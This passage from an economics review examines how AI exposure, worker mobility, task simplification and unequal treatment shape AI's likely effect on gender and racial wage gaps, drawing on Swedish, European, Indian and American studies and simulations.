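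A more direct test would randomly assign real applications to either a human recruiter or a language model. This would provide the comparison with human judgment that the tests of language models lack. It would also show who is hired and at what pay, which callback audits do not measure.

Differences in national rules could help separate the effect of technology from that of how work is organised. Goldin and Katz note that Spain requires pharmacists to own their pharmacies, while the United Kingdom does not. Both countries have had access to computerised records and standardised medicines. If the penalty for short hours fell equally in both, the likely cause is technology, but if it fell only in the United Kingdom, it is the growth of chains.

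Experiments can also test entry requirements. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite one by Cruces and colleagues, in which access to an AI assistant narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated workers on a business task. A similar experiment could give untrained women and men tasks from an occupation that few women enter, and measure whether AI helps one group more.

The dislike of being in a minority is harder to measure, because nobody observes what workers would have earned elsewhere. Henry and Sidorov show how to set limits on it. If an engineer earns $30 an hour and the minimum wage is $10, engineering pays her at most $20 an hour more than another job would. Combining such limits across many workers gives only a range of possible values for the dislike.

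An economist who has measured how a barrier responds to automation can run the model twice, once with the barrier fixed and once with it changing as measured. In the two-occupation example, if automation lowered the penalty from 20 to 15 percent, it would widen the gap by 4.5 log points through unit wages and narrow it by 3.7 log points through the penalty.

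## What do these models imply for AI?

Women are more exposed to AI than men in most countries, but exposure alone does not show whether AI will widen or narrow the gender wage gap. Simulations differ on the direction, and most of the changes they predict are small. They mostly leave out wage penalties and non-pecuniary barriers, so they cannot show how much of AI's effect on wage gaps depends on unequal treatment.

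### Who holds the exposed jobs

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) measures it by having a language model rate 18,797 work tasks in 124 countries. The model judged whether current technology could take over a meaningful part of each task, and whether it would mainly replace the worker or mainly help. Across the 88 countries with suitable employment data, the share of tasks in which technology would mainly replace the worker was 1.77 percentage points higher in women's jobs than in men's.

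If each occupation were as exposed in every country as it is in the average country, this gap would be 1.97 points. Differences between countries in each occupation's exposure reduce it by 0.20 points. Both parts come from the occupations and countries women work in, because the Atlas gives men and women in the same occupation and country the same score. Its scores therefore do not capture differences in what men and women do within an occupation.

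The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. When a second language model rated the same tasks without reference to a country, the two models' ratings of whether a task was exposed matched only 75 percent of the time. The Atlas also covers all automation, and AI is central to about 64 percent of the cases it counts as exposed. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which measures exposure to AI, finds women more exposed than men in most of 138 countries. The largest exceptions are countries where many women work in farming.

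Whether women or men appear more exposed to AI can depend on the index used. *AI and Women's Employment in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2025) ranks European jobs by two indexes that predate generative AI. Women held relatively many of the jobs with medium to high exposure on the first index, which is based on the human abilities that AI applications can match. The second index compares job descriptions with the wording of AI patents. By that measure, women were about three-quarters of workers in the least exposed tenth of jobs and a quarter in the most exposed tenth.

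Exposure also depends partly on barriers. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) finds that Indian graduates from the Scheduled Castes, groups once treated as untouchable, hold less exposed jobs than graduates from more privileged castes. The gap is largest among the youngest graduates. For graduates from the Scheduled Tribes, another disadvantaged category, the gap is more than three times as large in private companies as in the public sector, where quotas reserve jobs for them. In India, a low exposure score often means that a graduate did not get the kind of office job that AI could make more productive.

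### Why exposure is not a wage effect

An exposure score does not show whether pay will rise or fall. As with earlier equipment, that depends partly on how much more customers buy when the work becomes cheaper. Software that does half the tasks of both accountants and bookkeepers could therefore raise accountants' pay and lower bookkeepers'. Pay also depends on whether employers adopt the software and on how many more people can do the job once it becomes easier.

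*Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality* (Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues, 2026) used Swedish pay records to match an index of exposure to language models to the jobs of 2.5 million workers in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's average exposure was 0.548 and men's was 0.448. The gap shrank to 0.037 between men and women with similar education and experience in the same firm.

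Pay rose with exposure, by about 67 log points from the least to the most exposed occupation. Women's pay was 8.7 log points below men's overall, but 15.4 log points below that of men in equally exposed jobs. Women worked in more exposed occupations on average, which narrowed the pay gap, so they have more to lose than men if AI lowers pay there.

### If everyone keeps their 2021 job

Gardberg and colleagues then simulated what AI might do to the Swedish gender gap. They assumed that AI changes pay by 3 percent a year for five years, or 15.9 percent in total, in the most exposed occupation, and by proportionally less in others:

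new pay = old pay × (1 ± 0.159 × exposure)

The sign depends on how well AI complements the job, according to a separate index. Jobs above a cut-off on that index gain and jobs below it lose. Since nobody knows where the cut-off lies, Gardberg and colleagues tried every tenth of the scale:

| Which jobs lose pay | Change in the gender gap | In log points |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17% | −1.5 |
| The least complementary tenth | −2% | −0.2 |
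| The less complementary half | +7% | +0.6 |
| All | +20% | +1.7 |

The average exposure scores are enough to reproduce the top and bottom rows. If all jobs gain, women's log pay rises by log(1 + 0.159 × 0.548), or 8.4 points, and men's by log(1 + 0.159 × 0.448), or 6.9 points. The 1.5-point difference is 17 percent of 8.7.

Gardberg and colleagues show that the gap is sensitive to pay losses in a few jobs. If only the least complementary tenth of jobs lose pay, nearly all of the narrowing of the gap disappears, presumably because many women hold those jobs. They also conclude that AI is more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it, because the gap widens at most cut-offs. That doesn't follow, because counting cut-offs treats all of them as equally likely.

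These figures include only direct effects. Workers stay in their 2021 occupations, and unit wages do not respond to anyone's choices. The simulation multiplies the pay of everyone in an occupation by the same factor, so it leaves any wage penalty unchanged. Barriers affect the result only through the jobs women already held, and the simulation cannot separate barriers from other reasons women held those jobs.

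### When the nearby jobs are exposed too

Workers who lose pay in one occupation can move to another, but the jobs they could do most easily are often exposed as well. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) uses a Roy model to measure this. In Fan's model, a good data analyst is likely to be a good market researcher too, but no more likely than anyone else to be a good welder. Earlier models assumed a person's talents in different occupations are independent.

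Fan rated 306 occupations by how much cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill they use. The ease of moving between two occupations that use the same skill is

elasticity = θ / (1 − ρ)

where θ is 1.10 and ρ measures how closely talents within that skill go together. For cognitive skill ρ is 0.77, which gives an elasticity of 4.8. For manual skill it is 0.48, which gives 2.1. Between occupations that use different skills, the elasticity is only 1.1.

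If AI cuts the unit wage of data analysts by 10 percent and affects no other job, the number of analysts falls by about 40 percent relative to the number of market researchers. If AI also cuts market researchers' unit wage by 10 percent, analysts gain nothing by switching to market research. They can avoid the wage cut only by moving to less similar work, and their number falls by just 11 percent relative to the number of welders.

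When workers have few good alternatives, a fall in demand lowers their pay instead of moving them to other occupations. Fan estimates that 20 to 50 percent of a change in demand for an occupation shows up in its workers' wages, with an average of 36 percent. A model with the same elasticity between all occupations gives 30 percent. Cognitive skills transfer better than manual ones, so office workers should have better alternatives than factory workers did. But moves between occupations absorb less of a change in demand when it happens quickly. They absorbed about two-thirds of it as automation spread slowly after 1985, and would absorb less than a third at first if AI reached the same scale by 2030.

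Fan's results by race and gender cover automation between 1980 and 2010, not AI. The table gives changes in log points. The right-hand column takes each group's relative pay if nobody moves, adds the group's gain from moving, and subtracts white men's gain from moving.

| Group | Pay relative to white men if nobody moves | Gain from moving | Relative to white men after moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 1.26 | 0 |
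| White women | −2.49 | 1.35 | −2.40 |
| Black men | −5.19 | 1.48 | −4.97 |
| Black women | −3.39 | 1.21 | −3.44 |
| Hispanic men | −4.49 | 1.44 | −4.31 |
| Hispanic women | −4.23 | 1.15 | −4.34 |

Moving helped every group by about the same amount, so it hardly changed the gaps. In the earlier invented economy with two occupations, moving offset more than a third of the direct effect. With uniform elasticities, white men would gain 1.55 points from moving and white women 1.21, which would wrongly widen the gap between them by 0.3 points. In Fan's estimates, moving narrows that gap by 0.1 points.

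If the same holds for AI, simulations without reallocation, such as the Swedish one, may be a better guide to wage gaps than they seem. Caution is still needed, because Fan finds that automation lowered white women's pay relative to white men's, while Acemoglu and Restrepo find that it narrowed the gender gap. Fan rated tasks by whether machines could do them, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement from industries' falling labour shares, so the choice of measure can matter more than how workers move.

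### Language models in general equilibrium

Carpena and Galle simulate the effect of language models on nine broad occupations and 270 groups of American workers, defined by gender, education, age and region. They start from an experiment in which management consultants with access to GPT-4 worked 25.1 percent faster. They scale this gain for other occupations by the share of tasks that language models can do. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and later models are far more capable, so the simulated gains are probably too small.

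The estimate of how easily AI replaces workers is based on four million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. The elasticity of substitution is as high as 3 for occupations in which people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, and as low as 0.9 for those in which people mostly use it to learn, check or refine their own work.

Real pay rises in every occupation, by 3.5 percent for scientific technicians, 3.6 percent in administrative services and 4.8 percent for mechanics and drivers. Income, which also reflects changes in hours and employment, rises by 8.85 percent for men and 8.56 percent for women. The gender gap in income therefore widens by about 0.3 log points, roughly half of it in hourly pay. People who did not finish high school gain 9.3 percent and those with postgraduate degrees gain 8.6 percent, so AI slightly narrows the gaps between levels of education.

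The effect on the gender gap is tiny, partly because workers in the model move easily between occupations. Carpena and Galle divide occupations into routine and non-routine, and most workers switch more readily within each set than between them. Administrative services and machine operation are both routine, so a clerk in the model can become a machine operator fairly easily. Fan's skill ratings suggest this move is difficult.

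Carpena and Galle's formula for relative wages, (σ − ψ) / (κ + σ − 1), shows roughly how much the ease of moving, κ, matters. For administrative services, σ is 2.1 and ψ is 1.34. If κ is 2.9, a 10 percent fall in the occupation's relative cost lowers its relative wage by 1.9 percent. If κ is 1.1, Fan's figure for moves between different skills, the wage falls by 3.5 percent. Women hold most clerical jobs, so the simulation probably understates how much AI widens the gender gap.

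The model has no wage penalties or non-pecuniary barriers, and its groups are not defined by race. If few women are mechanics, the model treats women as less productive mechanics, so it cannot show what AI would do if garages treated women and men equally.

### When AI makes jobs easier

AI can also lower the skill that a task requires. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification, and find that it reduces wage inequality a great deal. In their model, workers have five kinds of skill: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. A worker whose skill falls short of what a task requires is less productive at it by the factor

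exp(−0.044 × shortfall²)

with skill on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the shortfall is squared, lowering the requirement by one step helps the least qualified workers most:

| Worker's shortfall before AI | Productivity before AI | After AI lowers the requirement by one step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 step | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 steps | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 steps | 67% | 84% | 25% |

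Althoff and Reichardt used language models to estimate how far AI can speed up, automate and simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24 percent. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly. But simplification also leaves workers less skilled, because in the model they learn by doing tasks that are a little too hard for them.

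Job advertisements support the idea that AI simplifies work. After 2022, employers asked for less specialised expertise in the occupations that Althoff and Reichardt expected AI to simplify most, and the difference kept growing until early 2026. There was no such trend before 2022. But the advertisements do not show who got the jobs.

The result also depends on who uses AI, since less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt add an adoption cost that is higher for these workers, inequality falls by 15 percent instead of 24 percent, and the rise in average wages shrinks to 0.3 percent.

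Althoff and Reichardt's model leaves out differences in gender and race, and it gives each occupation the same amenity value for everyone. They still suggest that simplification could partly restart the narrowing of the Black-white wage gap. They build on Hurst and colleagues' finding that the rising price of abstract work widened the gap after 1980, and reason that the gap should narrow if AI lowers the reward for the skills abstract work uses.

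This is plausible for the part of the gap that comes from unequal schooling. But Hurst and colleagues attributed to skill only about half of the barrier to abstract work. If AI simplifies a management job enough that a Black applicant becomes able to do it, the applicant still has to get past an employer who prefers white applicants. The audit by Braun and colleagues found large callback gaps in such jobs.

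The same mechanism could widen the gender gap even as overall inequality falls. In the model, AI lowers the value of verbal skill most and of manual and mathematical skill least. Degrees in engineering, mechanics and architecture therefore gain value relative to degrees in law, sociology and philosophy, and most engineers and mechanics are men.

Leaving out discrimination may also distort the model's estimates. Althoff and Reichardt estimate the value of skills from the pay and test scores of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. Young Black men in the survey scored lower on average than young white men, partly because of worse schools. If employers paid Black men less than equally skilled white men, some of that underpayment would appear in the estimates as an effect of lower scores. The estimated reward for skill would then be too high, and so would the estimated equalising effect of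 AI.

### What has happened so far

Studies of actual outcomes conflict with some of the simulations' assumptions. The Swedish simulation, for example, keeps women's share of each occupation fixed. But Albanesi and colleagues found that women moved into exposed occupations in 16 European countries between 2011 and 2019, when AI mostly meant software for prediction and pattern recognition. In occupations ranked 10 percentiles higher on exposure, the number of women, as a share of the country's total employment, grew 2.2 to 2.9 percent more. The difference for men and women together was about half as large, so women's share of the exposed occupations rose.

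The growth was fastest in countries where women's education had improved most relative to men's, which suggests that women were moving into skilled jobs rather than being left in declining ones. The study has no pay data and ends before generative AI. If the pattern has continued, more women work in exposed jobs now than in 2021, and both the gains and the losses in the Swedish simulation would be larger.

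Women use generative AI less at work than men do, which could cancel the gains. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports a gap of 4.1 percentage points across 35 European countries. The gap is 5.6 points between men and women with the same education and seniority, and 4.0 points after further controls for the type of job, industry and workplace.

In the Swedish scenario where every job gains, women's pay rises by 8.4 log points and men's by 6.9, so the pay gap narrows by 1.5 log points. If only people who used AI gained, this narrowing would disappear if women were about 18 percent less likely than men to use it. A difference in use of 4.1 percentage points is that large if fewer than about 23 percent of men use AI at work.

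The clearest evidence on jobs concerns age. Carpena and Galle cite payroll research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found that employment of early-career workers fell in American occupations exposed to AI, relative to other jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to help with it. In Carpena and Galle's own simulation, income rises almost equally for young workers (8.71 percent) and old workers (8.77 percent).

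The two results can both be right if young people who cannot get office jobs find equally good work elsewhere. That depends on the barriers they face and on how easily they can move, the point on which Fan's estimates are least optimistic. A young woman who would have become a payroll clerk has fewer alternatives if the growing trades are hostile to women.

### The missing counterfactual

To find out how much barriers shape AI's effect on a wage gap, an economist needs four runs of the same model: with and without AI, and with and without barriers. The part of the effect that depends on barriers is

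(change in the gap due to AI, with barriers) − (change in the gap due to AI, without barriers)

This calculation can be applied to the invented economy with routine work (A) and abstract work (B). After automation, the unit wage was $8 in A and $12 in B, and women in B faced a 20 percent wage penalty and a barrier z of 0.75. Suppose AI makes abstract work easier, so that the unit wage falls to $11 in B and rises to $9 in A.

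| What women face in B | Wage gap before AI | Wage gap after AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and barrier | 15.4 | 13.1 | −2.2 |
| Penalty only | 14.3 | 12.1 | −2.2 |
| Barrier only | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AI narrows the gap by 2.2 log points, but only because employers underpay women in the work that loses value. With equal treatment, AI would have no effect on the gap. A forecast that reported only the top row would make AI look like an improvement for women, even though it does not make their treatment fairer.

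A realistic model of AI's effect on wage gaps would combine unit wage changes like those of Althoff and Reichardt, skills that go together as in Fan's model, and penalties and barriers for each group in each occupation just before AI arrived. Fan provides part of the method, with three counterfactuals that keep technology, wage penalties or non-pecuniary barriers at their old values. But keeping a penalty at its old value shows only the effect of changes in that penalty. To learn how existing penalties shape AI's effect, an economist has to remove them from the model, which requires the less certain estimate of their size.

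The choice between a penalty and a barrier matters too, and it depends on how talent works. In Fan's version, a fraction δ of workers produce more when they are talented, and their pay reflects it. For the rest, talent only makes the job less tiring. Suppose that after AI arrives, women's share of an exposed occupation rises by 10 log points relative to men's, beyond what moves from similar jobs explain, and the pay gap in the occupation stays the same. With θ at 1.10, Fan's formulas give these results, in log points:

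| Share of workers whose talent raises their pay (δ) | Fall in the wage penalty | Fall in the non-pecuniary barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 (Fan) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.78 (Hsieh and colleagues) | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 0 |

The same data could therefore mean that employers started paying women more fairly, that the work became less hostile, or both. Economists can narrow the possibilities by following individual workers. If δ is high, the women who enter the occupation should be less productive on average than those already there, and tests or output records from before and after AI would show this.
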